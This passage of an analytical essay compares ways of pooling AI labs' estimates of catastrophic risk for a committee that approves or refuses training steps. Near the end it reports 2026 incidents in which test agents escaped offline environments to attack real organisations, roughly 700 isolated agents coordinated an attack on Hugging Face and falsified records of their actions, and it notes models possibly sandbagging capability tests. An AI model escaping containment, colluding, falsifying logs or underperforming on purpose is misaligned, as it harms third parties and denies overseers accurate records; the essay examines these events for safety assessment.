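Froolow concluded that ignoring the links between one person's answers might be lowering the result by about half, but that this did not invalidate an estimate already uncertain by a factor of ten. That is a fair reply for the essay's purpose, but an error of that size would be serious for a committee with a fixed limit. It is almost as large as the gap between 10.6% and 5.6% among Carlsmith's reviewers. The survey comparison is approximate because some answers are missing.

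Other critics disputed the 1.6% itself. Suppose you win a bet only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with each equally likely. Your chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%. Your overall chance is the arithmetic mean, 25%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If the simulated forecasts describe possible worlds with different levels of risk, as Froolow often put it, the same reasoning supports 9.7% over 1.6%.

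Froolow didn't insist on 1.6% and said that the spread of possible risks mattered more than any average of them. The spread is useful for deciding what to research, because evidence that distinguishes dangerous worlds from safe ones is valuable. But a committee that has to accept or refuse one irreversible step still needs the probability of catastrophe across all those worlds, which is the arithmetic mean.

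One defender of the geometric mean of odds thought the real problem was mixing different people's stage estimates. They argued that Froolow should have used that rule to pool each person's total, since it performs well on ordinary forecasting questions. They also argued that the arithmetic mean gives too much influence to anyone with a high estimate. If one of ten forecasters says 90%, the arithmetic mean can't fall below 9%, whatever the others think. But the proposal doesn't specify which total to use. Multiplying each person's own stage estimates gives a pooled figure of 2.3%, while the totals they stated directly give 23.2%.

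The essay didn't discuss this tenfold difference, the most interesting result in the survey. Froolow compared the 23.2% with the 18.7% from stage pooling and described people's answers as fairly consistent. But when odds are pooled, stage pooling can't give a lower figure than multiplying each person's stage estimates and pooling the products. The 18.7% could therefore be close to the stated totals even if hardly anyone's stage estimates multiplied to roughly their own total. Unless the missing answers badly distort the comparison, many respondents stated totals well above the product of their own stage estimates.

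The tenfold gap may have arisen because forecasters updated too little from one stage to the next, as in the multiple-stage fallacy, or because they included other routes to catastrophe in their totals. They may also have overestimated the total, as people did in Bar-Hillel's gambles. Rounding could matter too. Someone who gives three stages 5% each has already implied a risk below one in 8,000, but few people would write such a small number when asked for a total. Because the geometric mean of odds is so sensitive to tiny values, a handful of these people could produce much of the gap.

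### Later work

Good Judgment's 2023 project seems to be the most recent public survey to ask for both a full chain of stage estimates and an overall estimate. A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it, and asked them for the probability of existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100. During the project, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

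To find out why participants disagreed, the project had them look for *cruxes*, shorter-term developments that would change each side's estimate the most. Most of these would be settled by 2030. A crux can show what evidence would bring two labs' estimates closer together. But unlike a stage, it doesn't have to happen for the catastrophe to occur, so a committee couldn't multiply its probability with those of the stages.

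The two groups were still so far apart at the end that a pooled estimate would depend largely on the averaging rule. Weighting the groups' final medians equally gives 10.1% with the arithmetic mean and 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds.

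## Which method resists optimistic estimates better

A lab that wants permission to train its next system has a great deal to gain from a low estimate of catastrophic risk, unlike the forecasters in those surveys.

Neither pooling method is better at resisting every kind of optimism. All the labs, or only some of them, might shade their numbers downwards because they want the industry to go ahead. A lab might report a low overall probability without giving reasons. Whoever writes the questionnaire might also add stages or leave out routes to catastrophe, which can lower the pooled estimate even if every lab is honest.

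### When every lab shades its numbers

If every lab multiplies each of its k stage estimates by the same factor c, both methods give cᵏ times the honest result. With three stages and a 20% cut at each, cᵏ is 0.8³, or 0.512, so both results fall by about 49%. In the three-lab example, the estimate from bottom-line pooling falls from 6.4% to 3.3%, and the estimate from stage pooling falls from 2.6% to 1.3%.

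A much smaller cut would be enough to change the decision. If lab A lowered its estimate at every stage by only 8%, it would put the probability of misalignment at 0.46 instead of 0.50, which nobody would find suspicious. Bottom-line pooling would then give just under 5%, and the labs could go ahead.

The methods give different results if the labs understate their overall estimates instead. A lab that thinks it can get away with a 20% cut can make it once on a single number or three times on a list of three stages. If every lab makes the cut once, the 6.4% falls to 5.1%, which is still above the limit. However, a lab that reports only one number might cut it by far more than 20%, since nobody has anything to compare it with.

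### When only some labs do

Suppose five labs assess three stages. One lab gives each stage a probability of 0.8, and the other four give each stage almost zero. Bottom-line pooling averages the labs' overall estimates, which gives 0.8³ / 5, or 10.2%. Stage pooling averages the estimates for each stage to 0.16 and then cubes that, which gives 0.4%. If the four labs are understating the risk, bottom-line pooling reduces the fifth lab's estimate much less than stage pooling does.

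Suppose four labs give each stage a probability of 0.8 and the fifth gives each stage almost zero. If the fifth had agreed with the others, both methods would have given 51.2%. Its optimism lowers the estimate from bottom-line pooling to 41.0%, a fall of 20%, and the estimate from stage pooling to 26.2%, a fall of 49%.

In general, if m of n labs give each of k stages a probability of p and the rest give zero, the results are

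bottom-line pooling: (m/n) × pᵏ

stage pooling: (m/n)ᵏ × pᵏ.

Bottom-line pooling applies the fraction m/n once, while stage pooling applies it at each of the k stages. One optimist among n forecasters therefore lowers the bottom-line result by a fraction 1/n and the stage-pooled result by a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ.

Those formulas assume that the other labs agree with one another. When they don't, the damage depends on which lab is too optimistic. The table shows what happens in the three-lab example if one lab reports zero at every stage:

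| Lab that reports zero | Bottom-line pooling | Stage pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Lab A | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Lab B | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Lab C | 6.4% | 1.9% |

If the moderate lab B does this, the bottom-line pooled estimate barely changes, but the stage-pooled estimate falls by 60%. If lab A does it, both estimates fall sharply. Bottom-line pooling therefore protects against optimistic estimates only if the most worried lab stays honest, and anyone who wanted a lower number would know to pressure that lab.

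For other panels, bottom-line pooling is the more fragile method. Suppose there are two stages, and lab A gives both 0.5. Lab B gives them 0.9 and zero, and lab C gives them zero and 0.9. If lab A switches to zero for both stages, bottom-line pooling falls from 8.3% to zero, while stage pooling falls from 22% to 9%. This can happen when only one lab thinks the whole chain is possible, although the others are worried about parts of it.

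### A lab that exaggerates the risk

Linear pooling of bottom-line estimates also lets a single alarmist lab keep the result high. In a panel of five, one lab that claims catastrophe is certain keeps the average at 20% or more, and one that reports 25% brings it to a 5% limit even if the others report zero. With stage pooling, a lab that claims every stage is certain guarantees a result of only 1/nᵏ for n labs and k stages, or 0.8% for five labs and three stages. If the other four labs give each stage a probability of 0.2, that lab raises the result to 20.6% with bottom-line pooling and 4.7% with stage pooling.

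Exaggeration of this kind is plausible because the labs are competitors. If the leading lab is planning the step, its rivals might benefit from a refusal. A committee has reason to tolerate some false alarms, since it can usually undo an unnecessary delay but can't undo a catastrophe. But labs may stop submitting estimates if any one competitor can use the process to block them.

One possible defence is a *truncated mean*, which drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) analyses panels in which some experts are truthful and others try to mislead, and shows that a truncated mean is the best rule in one such setting when rules are judged by the size of their error. In the five-lab examples, dropping one report from each end makes the two pooling methods agree. Both give 51.2% when four labs are worried and almost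 zero when only one is. A lone optimist therefore has no influence, but neither does a lone pessimist, even if it is the only honest lab on the panel.

The paper's results are about experts' decisions, and it leaves probability forecasts to future work. It finds that even the best rule remains vulnerable to dishonest experts in more general settings.

### Near-zero estimates and the geometric mean

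Bottom-line pooling resists a lone optimist only under the linear pool. With the geometric mean of odds, a near-zero estimate drags down both methods, and bottom-line pooling suffers more. Here four labs give each of three stages 0.8, and the fifth lab's estimate varies:

| Fifth lab's estimate at each stage | Linear pool, bottom-line | Linear pool, by stage | Geometric mean of odds, bottom-line | Geometric mean of odds, by stage |
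|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 41% | 26% | 6.2% | 16% |
| 0.001 | 41% | 26% | 1.6% | 8.1% |

The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to the difference between tiny totals, here one in a million and one in a billion, as it was with Thorstad's estimates. If the fifth lab reported exactly zero at any stage, both methods would give zero. A committee that used this rule would at least need to set a minimum permitted estimate, and its choice would affect the result considerably.

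If the main worry is that some labs are too optimistic, pooling overall estimates with the linear pool is usually more robust. However, one exaggerated estimate of the risk can then block a safe step.

### The people who write the questions

Someone who wanted a low estimate could also get one by using more stages. Suppose the questionnaire splits each of the three stages in two. The four worried labs adjust their stage estimates so that their overall estimates stay at 51.2%, and the optimist again answers almost zero for every stage. Bottom-line pooling still gives 41%, but stage pooling falls from 26% to 13% because the optimist's answers now lower six stage averages instead of three.

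Leaving out a route to catastrophe lowers both results, unless the committee asks for the probability of any catastrophe the step might cause.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Researchers who want honest forecasts often use a *scoring rule*, which rewards or penalises a forecaster according to what happens. Under the *Brier score*, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Honest forecasts minimise the expected penalty. But a lab that believes the risk is 6% and reports 2% raises its expected penalty by only (0.06 − 0.02)², or 0.0016. Even if a penalty of 1 cost the lab $100 million, the lie would cost an average of $160,000, very little compared with the value of a new frontier model.

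*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules designed to keep experts truthful even when they care about the decision that follows from their forecasts. These rules would be hard to use for the overall risk of an AI catastrophe, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the committee refuses the step, and there may be nobody left to penalize the experts if it approves the step and catastrophe follows.

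A prize for the most accurate lab could cause a different distortion. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a model by Ottaviani and Sorensen in which the forecasters closest to the truth share a prize. These forecasters give their private information more weight than they would in an honest report, presumably because a forecaster who stands apart from the crowd shares the prize with fewer people if she is right. Such a contest might therefore push the labs' estimates further apart, which would tend to widen the gap between the two pooling methods.

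The closest theory concerns voting. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List ask when members of a group can gain by voting dishonestly. They return to the decision about a permanent university post, with three voters split like the judges in the contract case. One thinks the candidate is good at both teaching and research, another doubts only her research, and the third doubts only her teaching. If all three vote honestly on each quality, she gets the post, but the voter who doubts her teaching can prevent this by pretending to doubt her research as well.

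A direct vote on the post removes that temptation, because he can vote against it. Voting on the separate qualities is safe only if members care about judging each quality correctly. If everyone cares only about the result and votes accordingly, the two procedures lead to the same decision, because supporters vote yes on both qualities and opponents vote no on both.

That equivalence doesn't carry over to averaged probabilities. Suppose the labs that want to block a step report 1 at every stage, and those that want to approve it report 0. If m of n labs want to block it, bottom-line pooling gives m/n and stage pooling gives (m/n)ᵏ. When labs behave this cynically, the method determines how many of them it takes to block a step. In a panel of five with a 5% limit, one lab is enough under bottom-line pooling. Stage pooling with three stages requires two, because one lab produces an estimate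 of only 0.8%, while two produce 6.4%.

The theory that direct votes are safe from manipulation assumes that members want the group to reach the verdict they themselves believe. Dietrich and List point out that this may not be so. They imagine an oil company owner who accepts that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't want the group to accept it, because that would raise her taxes. A lab that believes the risk is 6% but wants the record to show 2% is in the same position, and neither pooling method gives it a reason to report its true estimate.

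Hiding the other labs' estimates would probably help less than hiding the other members' votes does in a vote. *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information* (2019) explains that a member who doesn't want to lie for nothing can't safely lie about a premise if she is unsure whether her vote will decide it. With averages, a lab that lowers its own estimate lowers the pooled figure at least a little. Under stage pooling, this holds if the other labs' estimates for the remaining stages are above zero.

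Research on probability forecasts has only recently addressed forecasters who want to influence the combined estimate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* lists this problem among its questions for future research. The later *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) cites work on adversarial experts and on experts who neglect base rates, meaning how common an event is in general.

### A low total without reasons

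When labs pool overall estimates, one unsupported low estimate has a limited effect on the average. If one of five labs reports 0.01% when its evidence supports 1%, the average falls by about 0.2 percentage points. But the other labs cannot tell whether the 0.01% reflects excellent safeguards, doubts about the system's capabilities or wishful thinking. A verbal rating such as "low" is even harder to challenge.

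Stage estimates make a claim of very low risk easier to examine. If three stage estimates multiply to 0.01%, at least one must be 4.6% or less, because 0.046 cubed is about 0.01%. A rival lab can then ask what evidence supports such a low figure for that stage.

This works less well when a lab lowers its estimates only moderately. Cutting each of its three estimates by a third reduces the product by 70%, yet each number might still fall within the range of honest disagreement. Rivals would have to notice that all three were lower than the evidence suggested.

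### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers at NASA, the US space agency, gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

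Pooling these two figures would have given about 1 in 200 with the linear pool and about 1 in 3,150 with the geometric mean of odds. The linear pool stays within a factor of two of the engineers' figure, however optimistic the managers are. Its estimate would have been the better one here, since Feynman himself concluded that the chance of failure was around one percent.

Feynman reached that conclusion by looking at the parts. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials answered that the earlier rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the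 probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half of that time. Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a probability of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. An independent consultant put the total risk from the engines at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and management at 1 in 100,000.

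Management's figure for the engines alone was the same as the lowest figure for the whole shuttle. Both could be right only if nothing else on the shuttle added noticeable risk, and the boosters' record ruled that out. Nobody could have spotted this contradiction from the overall figure alone.

Feynman suggested two explanations for management's confidence. NASA might have wanted to look reliable to keep its government funding, or the managers might have sincerely believed the number because they didn't communicate with their engineers. A committee would face the same doubt about a low estimate from a lab. It could ask the lab's safety staff and executives separately, since a large gap between their estimates would be a warning either way.

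The inquiry also shows how people can explain away evidence about a part. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a cutting experiment. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant the design had failed. For the engines, NASA moved from counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure to counting only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. A lab could lower its estimate for failed safeguards in the same way, by deciding after an incident that it didn't count. The committee should therefore settle the definition of each stage before it asks for estimates.

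Feynman thought much more highly of the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested it as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error as very serious. A rival lab could test safeguards similarly, though companies might be reluctant to give a competitor the access it would need.

The shuttle could be lost if either the boosters or the engines failed, whereas an AI catastrophe requires all three stages to happen. Component estimates for the shuttle add up to the total risk, so no one could make it look safe by multiplying them. Feynman's method supports checking estimates part by part, but not multiplying averages.

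### Containment failures in 2026

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 gave the public some evidence about the safeguards stage. In both cases, AI agents being tested on how well they could break into computer systems reached real systems outside the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models reached the internet from test environments that should have been offline, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that ran the environments had realised they had internet access. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look.

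If a lab presented this as a failure rate of six in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, the figure would be a poor estimate for the safeguards stage, which covers how often protections fail when a system is both dangerous and misaligned. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goals. The models also ran without the extra protections the company puts on its public products, which it believes would have blocked the behaviour. The more useful evidence is that nobody knew the environments were open, and that the monitoring missed the consequences for about three months. A lab that had counted on quick detection would have to revise that part of its estimate.

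METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the incident at OpenAI in which agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This matters for the stage estimate because isolation failed for many agents together, and monitoring that relies on such records may fail when a lab most needs it.

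If this evidence persuades lab C to raise its estimate for failed safeguards from 0.02 to 0.2, the stage-pooled estimate in the three-lab example rises from 2.6% to 3.5%, while the bottom-line pooled estimate rises only from 6.4% to 6.5%. The feature that protects bottom-line pooling from lab C's optimism also means that correcting the optimism barely changes the result. The correction would still matter to lab C's own decisions.

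Outside scrutiny has so far depended on the labs' cooperation. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. METR states that, except where it noted otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. It stands by its findings, but acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

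Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically. METR would also like independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations, according to The Decoder. With a shared log, a panel could check every lab's safeguards estimate against the same events.

### Scoring stages and scoring totals

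A committee can also score the estimates for some stages against actual results. Suppose an outside team is about to test a set of safeguards, and lab A gives them a 40% chance of failing while lab C gives 2%. A failure would favour lab A's estimate by 20 to 1, while a success would favour lab C's by 0.98 to 0.6, or about 1.6 to 1, so it would take about six successes to cancel one failure. The test is informative only if it resembles the real situation, and a test on a well-behaved system may not.

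Overall estimates are much harder to score fairly. Lab A puts the risk of the planned step at 18% and lab C puts it at 0.03%. If the labs take the step and nothing goes wrong, the evidence favours lab C by about 1.2 to 1. That is a correct use of Bayes' theorem, but a committee can score the estimates only if there has been no catastrophe, so it will only see results that favour the optimists. After several safe steps, lab C would look like the best forecaster even if each step had carried a serious risk.

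NASA had treated earlier successful flights as evidence that the eroding seals were safe. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. A committee that asked about the seals could have learned from the erosion before NASA lost a shuttle. Similarly, a committee that asks about AI safeguards can learn from containment failures before a catastrophe.

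Stage estimates are therefore clearly easier to scrutinize than totals given without reasons. The committee gets this benefit by asking for stage estimates and checking them, however it later pools the numbers.

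## Procedures that use both kinds of estimate

A committee can ask each lab for its stage estimates and its total, and compare the two before pooling. A mismatch may come from a mistake by the lab, or from a route to catastrophe that the stages leave out.

### Returning mismatches to the lab

The committee should ask for the overall estimate first, because lab staff who have just read a list of stages may give a lower one. It should ask for the stage estimates on another day, or from other staff, and multiply them.

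Suppose a lab gives two stages 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 20%, but puts the total at 30%. Rounding the stage estimates to the nearest 0.05 can't explain the gap, because the unrounded product would be at most about 22%. The committee sends the numbers back and asks what the lab wants to change. The lab might raise the second stage to 0.6 after reconsidering it on the assumption that the first has happened, or it might lower its total to 20%. It might also keep all three numbers because its total includes ten percentage points from routes outside the chain. In that case the committee should pool the 20% and the 30% separately, each with the other labs' figures for the same event.

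Only the lab knows which of these is right, so the committee should ask before it corrects anything mathematically.

Experts make mistakes that a check like this could catch. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, asked cybersecurity specialists how AI would change the numbers in a model of cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that one expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, which the expert had apparently ignored. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. SaferAI also tested one of its reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The test covered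 only one person, but a committee could repeat it on its own reviewers with little effort.

The comparison requires one extra question per lab and perhaps a second meeting. Passing it proves little, since among Carlsmith's reviewers, Thorstad's total of 0.00002% and Lifland's total of 30% both matched their stage estimates. A lab can also pass by multiplying its stage estimates and reporting the product as its total. Rival labs don't appear to have published full chains, so outsiders can't yet make the comparison for them.

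SaferAI has considered collecting both kinds of estimate. In the discussion of its post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a commenter argued that experts would do better if asked directly for the expected damage, because they could then allow for things that a fixed model omits, such as attackers making many more attempts once an attack becomes profitable. Krys, a SaferAI researcher, replied that experts found narrow questions easier and agreed on them more readily, and that experts asked for a total might each be picturing a different scenario.

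The commenter thought easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they probably disagree with how the organisers combined the parts. This seems right, and it suggests that if most labs' totals are well above their products, the committee's list of stages may be at fault. Krys similarly wanted to use totals to find where SaferAI's breakdown was unrealistic, but said that SaferAI had lacked the experts' time and the money to pay them.

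### Finding the nearest consistent numbers

Some mismatches will remain because a lab refuses to revise its answers. Osherson and Vardi's *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006) presents a method for making a panel's estimates *coherent*, which means that they obey the rules of probability. The method, called the *coherent approximation principle*, is to find the coherent set of numbers closest to the ones people gave. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) describes the idea behind it as "minimal mutilation".

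For the lab with stage estimates of 0.5 and 0.4 and a total of 0.3, one way to do this is to find the p and q that minimise

(p − 0.5)² + (q − 0.4)² + (pq − 0.3)².

The answer depends on how the committee measures distance. The last row of the table uses squared differences between logarithms, so that doubling a number counts as the same change whether it was large or small:

| | First stage | Second stage | Total |
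|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's answers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 30% |
| Nearest by squared differences | 0.53 | 0.44 | 23% |
| Nearest by squared log differences | 0.57 | 0.46 | 26% |

Simply averaging 20% and 30% would give 25%, so the extra mathematics makes little difference here.

The choice between squared differences and squared log differences matters much more when the risk is small. Lab B's stage estimates in the three-lab example multiply to 1.2%. If lab B had put its total at 5%, minimizing squared differences would give a reconciled total of 1.3%, while minimizing squared log differences would give 3.5%. Squared differences give the lower figure because lowering the total by almost four percentage points counts as a small change, while raising the product by that much would require a large change in at least one stage. The committee would then be giving the lab's direct estimate almost no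 weight, probably without meaning to.

The method can also pool a whole panel at once by finding the coherent set of numbers nearest to everyone's answers, but this does not settle the choice between stage pooling and bottom-line pooling. In the three-lab example, fitting one chain to the nine stage estimates and three totals by minimizing squared differences gives a risk of 2.7%. If the labs instead expressed the same opinions as probabilities of dangerous capability, of dangerous capability and misalignment together, and of all three stages, the nearest coherent numbers would be the simple averages, and the risk would be 6.4%. A technical decision about phrasing the questions would again determine whether the step passed a 5% limit.

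The approach is more useful for filling gaps. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, Predd, Osherson and Kulkarni extend linear averaging to people who contradict themselves or skip questions. A committee could then include someone like David Wallace, who left out Carlsmith's last premise. Combining estimates from labs that divide the path to catastrophe into different stages is harder. In *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, Pettigrew (2022) considers four proposals for problems of this kind and argues that none works.

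There is some evidence that these corrections help. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students about simple and complex weather events. None of the students gave coherent answers, but the researchers found coherent numbers close to each student's answers. In tests on real forecasting data, Predd and colleagues report "competitive forecasting gains" over other methods of combining forecasts.

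Part of the gain follows from geometry. Suppose a forecaster gives one event a probability of 0.2 and gives that event together with a second one 0.3, which is incoherent because the combination can't be more likely than the first event alone. The nearest coherent answer by squared differences is 0.25 for both. This lowers the sum of her two squared errors whatever happens. If neither event happens, the sum drops from 0.13 to 0.125. But if both happen, her squared error on the combined event rises from 0.49 to about 0.56. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the error on the catastrophe alone, which is the combined event a committee mainly cares about. It also doesn't cover chains of conditional estimates.

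A spreadsheet could do this calculation for three stages, but the result wouldn't show whether the estimates differ because of a mistake or because they mean different things. If the lab's 30% included other routes to catastrophe, reducing it to 23% would introduce an error.

### Giving consistent forecasters more weight

*Coherence weighting* gives less weight to forecasters whose estimates contradict each other. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) measure each person's incoherence from several related estimates and weight their forecasts accordingly. This is meant to make the pooled forecast more accurate. People who contradict themselves plausibly know less about the subject or have thought about it less carefully.

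When a chain has few stages, coherence may show only that a person calculated their total by multiplying their stage probabilities. Among the ten people who gave full estimates for Carlsmith's argument, only Kokotajlo gave a total far from the product of his stage probabilities. Halving his weight for this would lower the mean of the stated totals from 12.7% to 10.0%, and it would penalize the one person who had apparently thought about whether the product represented his view.

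If labs' weights depended on coherence, they would also learn to avoid the penalty. Any lab could get full weight by calculating its overall estimate from its stage estimates, and the committee would lose the independent overall estimate it had asked for. Coherence weighting therefore works better for forecasters who answer many related questions quickly than for companies with time to prepare and a stake in the result.

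### Putting the common cause into the model

A committee can also add a common factor, such as whether alignment is hard, to the chain as a separate event. Each lab estimates how likely alignment is to be hard, then estimates every stage twice, once assuming it is hard and once assuming it is easy.

This can remove the gap between the two methods. In the earlier example, one lab was sure that alignment is hard and the other was sure that it is easy. Stage pooling gave 12.5% and bottom-line pooling gave 36.5%. If both labs accept a probability of 0.9 for every stage if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy, they disagree only about whether it is hard. Averaging their answers to each question then gives an even chance that alignment is hard and a total risk of 36.5%. The two methods give different results again if the labs also disagree about what hard alignment would lead to. The limits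 that Pennock and Wellman proved also still apply.

Each extra cause makes the questionnaire longer. With three stages, one cause with two possible states requires seven estimates from each lab, two independent causes of this kind require 14, and three require 27. The labs would also have to agree on what "hard" means.

### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI built nine models of cyber attacks by people using AI. Each model estimates annual economic damage from the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. An attempt succeeds only if every required step does, so the part of the model that estimates the probability of success is a chain like the labs'.

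Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. Nine of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached took part, as individuals and not on behalf of competing AI developers. They followed the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their answers, and then estimate again. For each number they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. Each expert gave 50 such sets of answers, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability.

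To combine the nine experts' stage estimates, SaferAI runs a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert at random and takes every quantity from that expert's answers. The average result is therefore the average of the experts' own totals, although none of them had to state one. SaferAI thus collects stage estimates and then applies bottom-line pooling with the linear pool, which a committee of labs could also do.

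The treatment of dependence is weaker. SaferAI asked for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, and argued that these probabilities were enough to calculate the overall probability. That is true if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, but not in general. In the common-factor example with three stages, conditioning only on the previous stage gives 34% instead of 36.5%. The error could be larger for a longer chain.

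Murray and colleagues say their method allows for common causes, such as an attacker's skill, but they left these out of the cyber models for simplicity. As a result, the simulation keeps each expert's answers together but draws the uncertain values within them independently. If one source of doubt affects several steps, drawing independently underestimates the chance that all of them succeed, as squaring the average failure rate did for the two valves. Krys acknowledged that assuming independence was a limitation, but wasn't sure that modelling dependence would help if experts estimated the extra numbers badly.

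Tests may understate what an AI system can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the system deliberately underperformed. This is another common cause that could affect every model at once. Murray and colleagues expect it to outweigh any other parameter once someone models it explicitly. Labs that rely on similar tests could all underestimate dangerous capability for the same reason.

Modelling one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more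 than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

A much shorter questionnaire could ask for the total risk assuming that AI has certain capabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports such a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several specific capabilities. Labs could answer a similar question about catastrophe, and testing could later show whether the planned system had the capabilities. In the three-lab example, the average risk given dangerous capability is 7.4%. But a single conditional total again does not show whether a lab is relying on alignment or on safeguards.

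### Pooling estimates of security controls

Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, pool opinions earlier in the calculation. Their model estimates how often attackers will exploit known software flaws in one organisation's systems. The organisation's experts estimate how effective its security controls are, each giving a median and a 90th percentile. Shaffer and Voicu illustrate this with eight invented responses, which they combine with the linear pool, once with equal weights and once with weights based on the experts' self-rated expertise. As a precaution, they use the lowest of the resulting means and medians. When several controls protect against the same kind of attack, the model multiplies their failure probabilities as if the controls were independent.

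This amounts to stage pooling with some caution added at each stage, and the caution may not be enough. Suppose half the experts think that every control blocks 90% of attacks, and the other half think 50%. If the added caution lowers the pooled figure from 70% to 60%, the model has 16% of attacks getting past two controls. Multiplying each expert's own answers first and then averaging gives 13%, so the model's figure is the more cautious one. With four controls, however, the model gives 2.6%, which is lower than the 3.1% average of the experts' own products.

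When any one of several events is enough to cause harm, assuming independence has the opposite effect and overstates the risk if the events tend to occur together. Shaffer and Voicu describe 15 flaws in one piece of software, each with a 2% chance of being exploited. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 26%, but if attackers would exploit either all of them or none, the chance is only 2%. A committee that includes separate routes to catastrophe in its chain needs to check for both errors.

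The model also updates the experts' estimate with test results, which a committee could do for the safeguards stage. A committee that started with no opinion about a control's effectiveness and saw it block seven of ten test attacks would estimate its effectiveness at 67%. Everyday logs are less reliable because they omit undetected attacks, so a control that stops 70% of attacks and fails to detect the rest will look almost perfect. Shaffer and Voicu recommend deliberate test attacks to reduce this bias, and keep the experts' judgment to help offset it where there are no tests. They designed the model for a single organisation, so it doesn't deal with rival companies that might want to slant their answers.

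### Choosing what to ask

A committee can't examine every possible stage in detail. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the most informative questions by building *conditional trees*, diagrams showing how a forecaster's estimate of a distant outcome would change if certain earlier events happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Participants first estimated the overall probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100, then named plausible events that would change that estimate considerably.

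The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was and how their view of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which is high when the event is reasonably likely and would considerably change the forecaster's view.

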